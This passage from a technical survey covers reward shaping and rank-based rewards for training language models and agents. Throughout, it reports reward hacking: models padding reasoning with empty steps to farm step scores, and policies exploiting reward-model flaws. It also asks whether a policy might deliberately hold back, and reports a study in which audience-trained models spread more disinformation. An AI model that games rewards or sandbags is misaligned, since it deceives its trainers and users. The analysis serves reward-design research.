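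Subtracting a constant for each prompt should leave the best policy unchanged, with or without a KL penalty, so the gain must come from the way PPO learns or from something else in the method. One plausible explanation is that the critic no longer has to learn how high the reward model tends to score each prompt. Another is that the reward scale changed, because Shen and colleagues multiplied the contrastive rewards by the running average of the raw scores divided by the running average of the contrastive rewards. A larger multiplier weakens the KL penalty and lets the policy move further from the starting model. The formula is also risky early in training, when the policy and the starting model are nearly the same. The average contrastive reward is then close to zero, so the multiplier can become very large or even negative, which would reverse the reward.

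The biggest improvements came on prompts that the starting model had answered badly. This fits poorly with the paper's theory, which predicts that the method gives hard prompts less weight.

GRPO cancels the subtraction, so a baseline from the starting model is useful there only if the rule applies a nonlinear function to the difference, as PAR does. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes PAR as passing the difference from a reference answer through an S-shaped curve.

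### Reward progress without rewarding loops

When a designer adds rewards for progress on a long task, the agent may collect them without finishing, as the boat-racing agent did. Klassen (2016) quotes an early example in the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle, rewarding it for riding towards the goal but not punishing it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

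Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the last. Each step between positions gives a reward of −1 in either direction, and the step into the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 to the reward for every step forward between positions. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so the agent gains 1 from each trip back and forth and can repeat the trip forever.

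Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), a number that estimates how promising the state is. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra

F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much value a reward loses for each step of delay. In the bicycle example, γ is 1, and the potentials of the four positions are 0, 3, 6 and 9. A forward step between positions still earns an extra 3, but a step back now loses 3. The goal also has a potential of 9, so the final step earns nothing extra.

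| Route from the first position | No bonus | 3 for each forward step | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One trip back and forth, then the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| 100 trips back and forth, then the goal | −103 | 206 | −94 |

The potential-based bonus adds 9 to every route, so the direct route stays best. With γ at 1, the bonuses along a route of three moves add up to

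(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (Φ₃ − Φ₂) = Φ₃ − Φ₀

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out however long the route is. With discounting, the total after T moves is γ^T × Φ_T − Φ₀. The agent can't change where it starts, so only the final potential can favour one policy over another. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) therefore requires a potential of zero in every state that ends the task. The bicycle example doesn't need this rule because it has only one ending and no discounting.

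Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary. Apart from rescaling the original reward, any other added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environments, unless the designer can rule those environments out.

A potential works best when it approximates the future reward that a good policy would collect from each state. In Klassen's grid example, each attempted step towards the goal moves the agent about 0.8 steps closer on average and earns a reward of −1. A square eight steps away takes about ten attempts, so its potential is −10. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, shaping produces the same updates as adding the potential to the agent's initial estimates of future reward. The bonus therefore acts like an early hint, and a bad hint can slow learning even though the best policy remains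 the same.

### Progress rewards for reasoning and tools

Language models can also exploit rewards for progress. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems. They rewarded correct answers and added a second model's score for each reasoning step. Because the scores were positive, every extra step increased the total reward. The trained model learned to add steps that contributed nothing, and eventually wrote steps containing only a single word or an emoji.

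Before training, the model solved 24.9% of the test problems. Rewarding only correct answers raised this to 30.6%. When the reward also included the step scores, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data.

Gao and colleagues fixed this by rewarding each step with its own score minus the next step's score, with special treatment for the last two. If four steps score 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, their rewards are 0.3, −0.2, 0.8 and 0, which add up to the first step's 0.9. Extra steps can't raise the total above 1, compared with the 5 that a correct answer earned in these experiments. The first step's score still affects the total, so this isn't strictly potential-based shaping, but it leaves little reward for a model to exploit.

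The fix restored accuracy to 30.7%, almost exactly what it was without step scores. Adding a cap on each step's score raised it to 31.4%. In this experiment, preventing the farming mattered much more than any guidance from the step scores.

Two papers warn that progress rewards written by language models can have the same flaw. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that Text2Reward and Eureka generate reward functions without restricting them to differences in potential, so a bad reward function can change which policy is best. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that bonuses for every step can favour longer attempts or delay the ending. A one-time milestone bonus can't build up this way, but it can still lead the agent to choose a route through the milestone over a better one.

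A reward described as potential-based may not meet the conditions. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a reasoning-quality score as a potential and presents a proof that the best policy doesn't change. But the bonuses add up to the score of the finished response, which isn't zero. Two correct responses with reasoning scores of 0.9 and 0.4 would therefore earn different totals, although a reward for correctness alone would score them the same. A designer may want to reward better reasoning, but that changes the goal.

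*TACO* (2026) applies the idea to agents that use tools. It tests whether the agent would answer correctly before and after using a tool, and rewards the difference. An agent that was wrong and becomes right earns 1, one that was right and becomes wrong loses 1, and one that was right both times earns nothing. This discourages pointless tool calls. But if the algorithm credits the difference to the whole attempt, including the reasoning before the tool call, the agent can gain by answering wrongly at first. A large reward for the final answer doesn't remove this incentive, because an agent that starts wrong and corrects itself gets the same final reward as one that was right throughout. *TACO* describes the link to potential-based shaping as an argument for the form of the reward, not a guarantee, partly because GRPO normalises whole attempts.

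Sources differ on whether the potential can change during training. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, the guarantee still holds if it does. *Length Value Model* (2026), which proposes a potential for progress towards finishing an answer, recommends keeping it fixed because the standard guarantee doesn't directly apply otherwise. By the cancellation argument, a changing potential is safe if the algorithm uses the same value for a state when the agent leaves it as when the agent entered. Suppose an agent earns 3 on entering a state, and an update then raises the state's potential to 5. The terms cancel if the algorithm subtracts 3 when the agent leaves, but if it subtracts 5, the agent loses 2 purely because of the update. Updating the potential only between attempts avoids this problem within each attempt.

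Some tasks need a progress reward that doesn't cancel out when the agent returns to where it started. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a test called RingWorld, in which an agent has to keep moving clockwise around a loop. Any potential returns to its starting value after a full lap, so potential-based bonuses for the lap add up to zero. In this test, a reward based on a score for each position failed, but one based on comparing pairs of observations worked.

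Chen and colleagues trained a model to compare the current observation with an earlier one and give 1 for progress, −1 for a setback and 0 if the result was uncertain. They combined this comparison with a score for the current observation. The combined reward and an earlier method that scored single observations both reached 100% success on six simpler tasks, but the combined reward did better on four Minecraft tasks.

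| Minecraft task | Earlier method, single observations | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|
| Combat a spider | 53% | 85% |
| Milk a cow | 50% | 95% |
| Shear a sheep | 47% | 70% |
| Hunt a cow | 29% | 52% |

These averages come from only three training runs per method, using the best checkpoint from each, so the exact gaps are uncertain. The reward also depends only on the direction of a change, not its size. If a designer compared consecutive observations this way, ten small advances followed by one large retreat would give a total reward of 9, even if the agent ended where it began.

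### Compare the policy with its own record

*Ranked Reward* (Laterre, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) used a policy's recent scores as the baseline for a packing problem. The agent had to fit a set of blocks into the smallest possible box, and a perfect packing scored 1. The algorithm kept the last 250 scores, which covered five rounds of training, and set a threshold at a chosen percentile of them. A solution received a reward of 1 if it beat the threshold or was perfect, and −1 if it scored below the threshold. Ties below a perfect score received 1 or −1 at random, because a guaranteed 1 would have let the policy collect the full reward without improving.

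The table gives the trained networks' average scores on new problems, without the full system's search over possible moves.

| Threshold | 3D, 10 blocks | 3D, 50 blocks | 2D, 10 blocks | 2D, 50 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw score) | 0.807 | 0.762 | 0.938 | 0.960 |
| 50th percentile | 0.902 | 0.838 | 0.953 | 0.960 |
| 75th percentile | 0.903 | 0.816 | 0.926 | 0.952 |
| 90th percentile | 0.871 | 0.817 | 0.950 | 0.958 |

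The self-baseline helped substantially on three-dimensional packing problems but made little difference on two-dimensional ones. A threshold at the 75th percentile gave the best results during training, while one at the 50th generalized better to new problems. Laterre and colleagues suggest that ranking helped because it separated near-ties. In one set of problems, a perfect packing scored 1.0 and the next best scored 0.96. With a suitable threshold, that small gap determined whether the agent won or lost.

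The method compares scores from different problems, so the agent can win because a problem is easy or lose because it is hard, however well it plays. Laterre and colleagues tried having the agent play the same problem several times, much as GRPO samples a group of responses for each prompt. This did not improve results further, probably because their problems were about equally hard.

Like a prize for the top rank, a high threshold encourages risk-taking, because a safe method that always scores just below the threshold never earns the reward.

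A moving threshold makes the reward a poor measure of progress. If about a quarter of outputs beat the 75th percentile, the average reward stays near −0.5 whether the policy is improving or getting worse, so the designer must also log the raw scores. Hacks can also set the threshold. Once more than a quarter of recent outputs use a hack that scores 40, the threshold becomes 40. The hacks then tie and average 0, while every legitimate output with a lower score gets −1.

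### Does a rising baseline make a model hold back?

In theory, standard training gives a policy no built-in reason to keep its own target low, and *Ranked Reward* provides some evidence for this. The threshold rose with the agent's scores, yet scores improved faster at all three threshold settings than when the raw score was the reward. But the agent was a block-placing network that couldn't reason about its own training. A language model that understood the scheme might behave differently, which these experiments didn't test.

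Updating the starting-model baseline raises the same question. Shen and colleagues suggest training in rounds, with each round's final policy supplying the baseline answers for the next. The answers are fixed before a round begins, so the policy can't make them worse during that round. Holding back would increase reward only in later rounds, which the training objective doesn't include.

When one attempt contains several scored drafts, an agent rewarded for improvement can earn more by starting with a weak draft. The designer can remove this advantage by measuring progress from the state before the agent does anything. If an empty page has a value of 0, drafts worth 2 and 8 earn 2 + 6 = 8, while drafts worth 7 and 9 earn 7 + 2 = 9. The first draft's value cancels out, so the agent earns the value of its final draft. If the designer still rewards only the gain between drafts, a fall in first-draft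 scores during training is a warning sign that the policy has learned to start slowly.

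## Pay by rank

A rank reward compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same prompt, so the designer needs neither a threshold nor a record of past scores. The judge only has to put the attempts in order, which is often easier than giving each one a reliable score. In the translation test described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro ordered more pairs correctly when it saw the whole group than when it scored each translation alone.

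The simplest version is the rank rule defined earlier. The judge compares every pair of outputs in the group, and each output's reward is its win rate, the share of the others it beats.

If the judge is consistent and allows no ties, the win rates in a group of eight are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. After GRPO normalises them, the advantages are always 1.53, 1.09, 0.65 and 0.22 for the top half, and the same numbers with a minus sign for the bottom half.

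Ranking therefore discards the size of an outlier. With raw scores, one enormous score in a group of eight gets an advantage of about 2.65 and pushes the other seven down to about −0.38 each. With win rates, it gets 1.53, and the next three attempts also get positive advantages.

Evolution strategies, an older family of search methods, make many randomly altered copies of a set of parameters, score each copy, and move the parameters towards the alterations that did well. Many versions replace the scores with ranks before moving the parameters, again so that one extreme score can't determine the whole step.

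### Is it the ranking or the judge?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, tried using win rates as the reward for image generation. They trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image model, on 5,000 prompts with eight images per prompt. In the baseline runs, a reward model scored each image on its own, and the scores kept rising while the images got worse. With HPSv2 as the reward model, colours became oversaturated and quality collapsed at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

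In the Pref-GRPO run, a model called UnifiedReward-Think picked the better image of each pair, and each image's win rate was its reward. The images kept FLUX's original style. But this run changed both the reward rule and the judge, so Wang and colleagues added a control that changed only the rule. They kept UnifiedReward as the judge, compared its separate scores within each group, and used the resulting win rates as rewards.

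| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| The same scores as win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Pairwise judge's win rates | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Both benchmarks measure how well images match their prompts, and UniGenBench comes from the same paper. The control run drifted much less towards dark images than the run on raw scores, which suggests that the comparison itself helped, and not only a better judge. But the evidence for the drift is a set of sample images, not a measurement of darkness. Of the 5.84 points that separate Pref-GRPO from raw scores on UniGenBench, changing the rule accounts for only 0.70, and the rest came with the new judge.

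Wang and colleagues blame the drift on GRPO's division by σ, which enlarges the gaps between near-identical scores. They argue that win rates avoid this because win rates are more spread out. That can't be the full explanation, since GRPO divides win rates by their σ too. After the division, the average squared advantage in a group is 1 under either rule. The control changed how the squared advantage is distributed within the group, particularly how much goes to an image that scores far above the rest. If the darkest images were often such outliers, ranking would slow the drift. This guess could be tested against the reward logs.

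Pref-GRPO also tolerated some bad judgements. When Wang and colleagues reversed each comparison with 10% probability, the UniGenBench score fell only to 67.92.

### Tournaments that need fewer comparisons

Comparing every pair in a group of G outputs takes G × (G − 1) ÷ 2 comparisons, which is 28 for a group of eight and 120 for a group of sixteen. In a timing test of Pref-GRPO, switching from scores to win rates raised the time spent on rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per step for groups of eight, and from 5 to 22 seconds for groups of sixteen. Comparisons take longer when each output is a long record of an agent's work.

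In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to rank attempts with less computation while training agents to plan trips and research questions on the web. When a language model scored each attempt separately, most scores fell in a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and repeated scores of the same attempt varied about as much as scores of different attempts. ArenaRL's judge instead reads two attempts together, including the reasoning and tool calls, in both orders to cancel any preference for the one it sees first.

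The format they chose is a seeded knockout:

1. The policy produces one attempt by always taking the most probable next token, and the others by random sampling.
2. The judge compares each sampled attempt with that first one. The scores give a provisional order, or seeding, after G − 1 comparisons.
3. A knockout bracket pairs the highest seed with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. Finding a winner takes another G − 1 comparisons.
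4. Attempts rank by how far they got, and average scores separate those that went out in the same round. The reward is 1 − rank ÷ (G − 1), where the winner has rank 0.

The table compares formats for groups of eight. The result is the trained agent's average win rate on Open-Travel, a set of trip-planning tasks, against reference plans from strong commercial models.

| Format | Comparisons per group | Win rate |
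|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0 | 16.4% |
| Against the first attempt only | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (pairs attempts with equal records) | about 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round-robin (every pair) | 28 | 32.9% |

Seeding appears useful because a random draw can pair the two best attempts in the first round, eliminating one of them early. The seeded knockout nearly matched the round-robin with half the comparisons. Gaps this small may be noise, however, and the knockout did better on two of the five task types.

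With groups of sixteen, the win rate rose to 41.8%. The next table compares ArenaRL with GRPO and GSPO, a GRPO variant that clips updates for whole responses. Both baselines scored each response separately. For the research tasks, the win rate counts only attempts that produced a valid answer.

| Method | Travel win rate | Research win rate | Valid research answers | Writing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
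| Before reinforcement learning | 16.4% | 16.7% | 32% | 72.2 |
| GRPO | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% | 73.6 |
| GSPO | 17.2% | 25.2% | 21% | 73.0 |
| ArenaRL | 41.8% | 64.3% | 99% | 80.3 |

These gaps overstate the effect of ranking alone. ArenaRL's judge was given the reasoning and tool calls, while the baselines' judge was given only the final answers. Qwen3-Max judged training and was also one of the two judges in the agent evaluations. Human and AI verdicts agreed 73.9% of the time, which is somewhat reassuring.

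*ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a later paper, contains a fairer comparison. Pref-GRPO ran on the same tasks and with the same judge model as GRPO, and its judge saw only final answers. Pref-GRPO won 32.2% of travel comparisons, against 16.4% for GRPO, and gave valid research answers 96% of the time, against 17%. Comparing answers therefore helped even when the judge saw no reasoning. The result still doesn't separate the effect of the rank rule from that of the better judgements a model may make when it sees two answers together.

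They also measured costs on Open-Travel, for eight prompts with sixteen attempts each.

| Method | Judge calls | Tokens (millions) | Training time | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 128 | 0.29 | 57 min | 16.4% |
| Pref-GRPO | 960 | 3.87 | 2 h 2 min | 32.2% |
| ArenaRL | 240 | 1.52 | 1 h 16 min | 35.9% |
| ArenaFlow | 248 | 1.97 | 1 h 22 min | 55.4% |

ArenaRL scores lower here than in its own paper because this run skipped the initial training on example solutions. ArenaFlow keeps the knockout format, but its judge also names the steps that decided each match, and those steps get extra credit, especially if they won a late round. The judge also writes down reusable tactics, which the algorithm adds to later prompts. Without the store of tactics, the win rate fell to 41.2%, so much of the gain over ArenaRL came from information that a rank doesn't contain.

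### Rank a whole list at once

Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, trained a model to rank four responses at a time. Their method, RLRR, then merges these rankings for a group of responses. It places correct answers above wrong ones and, among correct answers, much shorter ones above longer ones. It uses the model's order for the rest.

When a program can check the answer, RLRR can use the rank as a tie-breaker:

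R = correctness + 0.1 × tanh(n ÷ r − 1)

Here correctness is 1 or 0, r is the response's rank, where 1 is best, and n is the lowest rank. The function tanh rises from 0 and flattens out at 1. With eight ranks, the bonus is 0.1 for first place, 0.076 for fourth and 0 for last. Because the bonus is so small, a wrong answer can never receive a higher reward than a correct one. Because it varies with rank, a group in which every answer is correct still provides a training signal.

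GRPO can undo this scaling. If all eight answers are correct, dividing by σ cancels the factor of 0.1, and the lowest-ranked answer gets an advantage of about −1.6. RLRR prevents this by clipping advantages to at least −0.001 for correct answers and at most 0.001 for wrong ones.

The table shows average accuracy on eight maths tests and two logic tests. DAPO is a useful comparison because it discards groups in which all attempts pass or all fail.

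| Method | Maths, 1.5B model | Logic, 1.5B | Maths, 8B model | Logic, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 53.4 | 12.5 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| DAPO | 54.0 | 17.6 | 64.2 | 63.3 |
| RLRR, rank as tie-breaker | 55.4 | 24.8 | 65.9 | 64.8 |
| RLRR, rank alone | 55.5 | 18.8 | 64.1 | 61.9 |

Using the rank as a tie-breaker beat both baselines throughout, while rank alone did slightly worse than DAPO on the larger model. There is therefore little reason to discard a checker's results when one is available.

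Niu and colleagues also ran a control similar to the one for images. In writing tasks, they trained a small model on the scores of two ordinary reward models, and then on the same scores converted to ranks. The conversion raised results from 72.9 to 73.6 with one reward model and from 73.1 to 74.7 with the other, while the list-reading model reached 81.3. In both papers, converting existing scores to ranks brought a small gain, and using a model built to compare responses brought a large one. The list-reading model also had different training data, so its lead doesn't come only from seeing responses together.

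### Rank against the starting model's answers

A reward can also depend on how an output ranks against a fixed set of answers from a reference model. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO), Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) set each output's reward to its quantile q, the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. An output with a quantile of 0.9 scores at least as well as 90% of those answers.

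If scores vary continuously, so that ties don't occur, the quantiles of the reference model's own answers are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. To see why, take the score that 30% of reference answers fall at or below. A reference answer has a quantile of 0.3 or less exactly when its score is at or below that level, which happens 30% of the time by definition. The same argument works for every level t between 0 and 1:

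probability that q ≤ t = t

The shape of the original score distribution doesn't matter unless scores are tied. For example, if 60% of reference answers fail a test and 40% pass, every failure has a quantile of 0.6 and every pass has a quantile of 1. Matrenok and colleagues give a separate formula for rewards with only a few possible values.

Uniformity solves a practical problem with the KL-penalty formula. Its rescaling step divides by the average of e^(R/β) over everything the reference model might write, which is normally too hard to calculate. For a uniform quantile it is a simple integral:

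Z = ∫₀¹ e^(q/β) dq = β × (e^(1/β) − 1)

With β at 0.1, Z is about 2,203. The algorithm can then calculate that an output's probability should change by a factor of e^(q/β) ÷ Z, and use stored answers to train the policy towards that target.

The formula also limits the effect of outliers. At this β, the best possible output becomes about ten times as likely as in the reference model, whether it scores 40 or 4,000. A median output falls to about 7% of its reference probability, and only outputs above roughly the 77th percentile become more likely. However, if the top 5% of the reference model's answers are reward hacks, hacks will make up about 39% of the ideal policy's answers.

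Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with three methods that also train on stored answers: DPO, SimPO and REBEL. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with QRPO had the highest length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 with both training datasets, at 50.6% and 49.8%. SimPO was second, at 49.2% and 47.0%. Results with a Mistral model were mixed. On LeetCode problems, programs written by QRPO-trained models passed 32.7% of tests on average, compared with 30.2% for DPO. The other three methods all use differences or preferences between answers, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of using quantiles instead of raw scores.

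The best runs on one dataset used a single reference answer per prompt. With one reference answer, the estimated quantile can only be 0 or 1, so the rule becomes a fixed threshold at that answer's score. A designer who wants finer distinctions needs more reference answers. In the experiments, adding reference answers helped mainly when the training answers resembled the reference model's own.

### What the order leaves out

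Ranking within a group rewards the best attempt even when every attempt is useless. The best of eight bad answers gets the same advantage, 1.53, as the best of eight excellent ones. A separate check can prevent this, such as RLRR's clipping, which stops wrong answers from gaining. Comparing outputs with reference answers also helps. In QRPO, an output that beats only 30% of the reference answers becomes less likely, even if the other attempts are worse. But using the same quantiles as rewards in GRPO brings the problem back, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

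Ranking counts a narrow win as much as a wide one, so it shrinks the reward for real breakthroughs as well as for hacks. If the attempts are equally good, a judge that must choose a winner ranks them by noise. In a group of eight, if the judge decides every pair by a fair coin toss, the win rates typically have a standard deviation (σ) of about 0.19, compared with 0.33 for a consistent order. The smaller spread is a useful sign that the order is random, but GRPO removes the difference when it divides by σ, and converting the win rates to ranks removes it even earlier. Allowing the judge to declare a tie is a simple improvement.

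A response that exploits a flaw in the judge still ranks first. Ranking may reduce its advantage, but that advantage is the largest in the group, so at best the policy learns the hack more slowly. Milder biases also affect the ranking, so if the judge scores long answers higher, the longest one tends to rank first.

Pairwise preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose a judge prefers whichever answer is better on at least two of three qualities, and three answers rank as follows.

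| Quality | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

Pairwise comparisons of three answers can form a cycle, in which A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. In a round-robin, each answer wins half its matches, so the group provides no training signal. In a knockout, the winner depends on the draw. If B meets C first, B goes through and loses to A, but if A meets B first, A goes through and loses to C.

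An answer's win rate also depends on which other answers are common. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. When B becomes common, A wins more often. Once A is common, C wins more often, and then B does again. The policy could repeat this cycle while beating its recent versions every time, so a designer should also compare it with a fixed set of old answers.

### Models that compete for an audience

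Companies, campaigns and influencers already compete for customers, votes and attention, and a model can be trained on the outcome. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. Each model wrote two versions of each text, and twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority chose and discarded the other.

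El and Zou had the trained models compete against the untrained ones on new items, and used GPT-4o to check the messages against the source material. The table shows the share of messages GPT-4o flagged for misrepresenting a product or spreading disinformation.

| Task and model | Win rate against untrained model | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
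| Sales, Llama | 56.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4% | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 55.4% | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.8% | 7.8% | 6.6% |

A second training method, which also taught the model to predict the audience's comments, produced the largest change. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, and its win rate reached 57.5%. Populist rhetoric in campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts also rose for both models under both methods. These increases occurred even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful.

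The relative increases seem larger than the absolute ones because most messages were clean both before and after training. Winning and deceiving also did not always rise together. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won almost no extra sales, and Llama's posts became more accurate while winning more attention. Some of the figures paired in the abstract come from different runs. The 6.3% gain in sales is from Llama trained only on winning pitches, while the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is from Llama trained with the second method.

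The audience was simulated too, though one result also held with people. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The figures compare trained models with untrained ones, so they can't separate the effect of competing from the effect of fine-tuning on the model's own writing.

The audience chose between messages, so a false claim hurt a message's chance of winning only if the claim looked false. A designer can change that by checking each message against the facts and letting only accurate ones compete.

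Training several systems against each other would make the problem harder to notice. If two equally good rivals each learned to exaggerate in response to the other, both would still win half the time, so the problem wouldn't appear in the reward log. This is a prediction from the rule, because El and Zou trained each model once and didn't simulate this escalation. It gives developers a reason to track the absolute rate of deception. Rivals that share an environment may also gain by sabotaging each other, as workers in a tournament do.

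### Pay mainly for the best attempt

Some users run a model many times and keep the best result. For them, a reward can depend on the best of k attempts instead of the average. On pass-or-fail tasks this measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. If each attempt passes with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a small rise in p increases it by k × (1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. For the ordinary pass rate, this multiplier is always 1.

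| Pass probability | pass@8 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | 7.5 |
| 0.10 | 57% | 3.8 |
| 0.50 | 99.6% | 0.06 |

Training on pass@8 therefore gives most weight to problems that the policy rarely solves and almost none to those it solves half the time, although these matter to someone who asks only once. It can't help with a problem that the policy never solves, because no attempt gets a reward.

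For graded scores, the group's reward is its best score. A designer can credit each attempt with the group's best score minus the best score among the other attempts. An attempt can't affect the others' scores, so the subtraction leaves the average update unchanged. Only the best attempt gets credit, equal to its margin over the runner-up. In the speed-up example with scores of 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 and 40, the hack gets 38.7 and the three legitimate attempts get nothing. Dividing by σ would limit the hack's advantage, but would also make a win by a tiny margin count as much as a win by a large one.

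Rewarding the best of eight attempts can raise the best score while lowering the average. In the earlier choice between a safe method (always 9) and a wild one (12 one time in ten, otherwise 0), the ideal policy under this reward uses the wild method about 65% of the time. Its best score in eight attempts averages 10.1, compared with 9 for a policy that always plays safe, but a single attempt averages only 3.9.

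That trade makes sense when searching for a new proof or a record-breaking program, because failures waste only compute and a reliable checker can find the one success. It is a poor choice for a medical assistant, whose user sees only one answer. It is also risky when the checker has flaws, because more attempts make it more likely that a hack gets the top score. If 1% of attempts contain a hack that always scores highest, a hack will come first in about 8% of groups of eight and 47% of groups of 64.

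A designer who wants single answers to be as good as the best of many can use QRPO instead of pass@k. Matrenok and colleagues explain that QRPO's ideal policy approximates choosing the best of 1/β + 1 answers from the reference model, or eleven when β is 0.1. The policy learns to produce answers of that quality on the first try. Pass@k doesn't require every answer to be good, since seven of eight attempts can fail without lowering the reward.

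## Cap the reward

Unlike a rank reward, which depends only on the order of scores, a capped reward still reflects the size of the differences between scores below the cap. A designer can therefore reward a large improvement more than a small one while limiting the reward for any single extreme score. A cap suits scores that track quality over their ordinary range but become unreliable above it.

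### Ceilings, moving ranges and curves

A cap can take several forms:

- **Hard ceiling:** The reward stops rising at a fixed limit.
- **Moving range:** The algorithm clips each score to between μ − s and μ + s, where μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores so far.
- **Sigmoid:** The reward is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Here x is usually the output's score minus the score of a reference answer.
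- **Log-sigmoid:** The reward is the natural logarithm of the sigmoid. It levels off at 0 for high scores but has no lower limit.

The table applies each form to the same five scores. The moving range has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Score | Ceiling of 2 | Moving range | Sigmoid | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −3 | −1 | 0.05 | −3.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | −0.31 |
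| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

### A cap changes which gambles are worth taking

Suppose one method always scores 1, and another scores 10 with a probability of 15% and otherwise 0. Without a cap, the second method averages 1.5, so training favours it. With a cap of 2, it averages only 0.3, so training favours the first. The switch happens at a cap of about 6.7, where 15% of the cap equals 1. Like a rank reward, a cap discourages real breakthroughs as well as hacks.

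A lower limit has the opposite effect because it reduces the penalty for disasters. Suppose a trading agent can hold cash for a reward of 0, or make a bet with a 60% chance of gaining 1 and a 40% chance of losing 10. The bet's average reward is −3.4. If the designer clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the average rises to +0.2, and training favours the bet over holding cash.

The sigmoid is bounded above and below, so its effect on risk-taking depends on whether the policy is ahead of the reference or behind it. Above the reference, a sure lead of 2 earns 0.88, while an even chance of 0 or 4 earns 0.74 on average. Below the reference, a sure score of −2 earns 0.12, while an even chance of −4 or 0 earns 0.26 on average. The sigmoid therefore encourages caution on prompts where the policy is ahead and risk-taking where it is behind. The log-sigmoid favours the sure result in both cases.

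### A sigmoid around a reference answer

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, a paper revised in 2026, compared several of these forms in the same training setup. Their own method is PAR, short for Preference as Reward:

R = sigmoid(r − r_ref)

where r is the reward model's score for the new answer and r_ref is its score for the starting model's answer to the same prompt. In a Bradley–Terry model, this is the estimated probability that a judge would prefer the new answer. An answer level with the reference earns 0.5, and no lead can earn more than 1. With several reference answers, PAR averages the probabilities. Ten was the default, but one worked about as well.

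The policy was Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model that the researchers had first fine-tuned on good answers. They then trained it with PPO for one pass through about 33,000 examples. The reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs, so the policy had plenty of errors to exploit. DeepSeek-V3 then compared each trained model's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0 with those of the starting model. The win rates below are adjusted for answer length. MT-Bench tests two-turn conversations and is scored out of 10.

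| Reward | Win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 899 | 4.6 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.9 |
| Moving-range clip | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.3 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.8 |
| Min–max | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.9 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.1 |

Min–max scaling rescales each score by the lowest and highest scores so far, so rewards run from 0 to 1. Subtracting the running mean and dividing by the running standard deviation, which sets no limit on the reward, also ended at almost 0%.

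The models that collapsed wrote long answers full of phrases the reward model scored highly. In a later run without a cap, a user asked how the price of a Caribbean trip compared with that of a trip to Las Vegas, and the model wrote praise for the beaches and resorts without comparing any prices.

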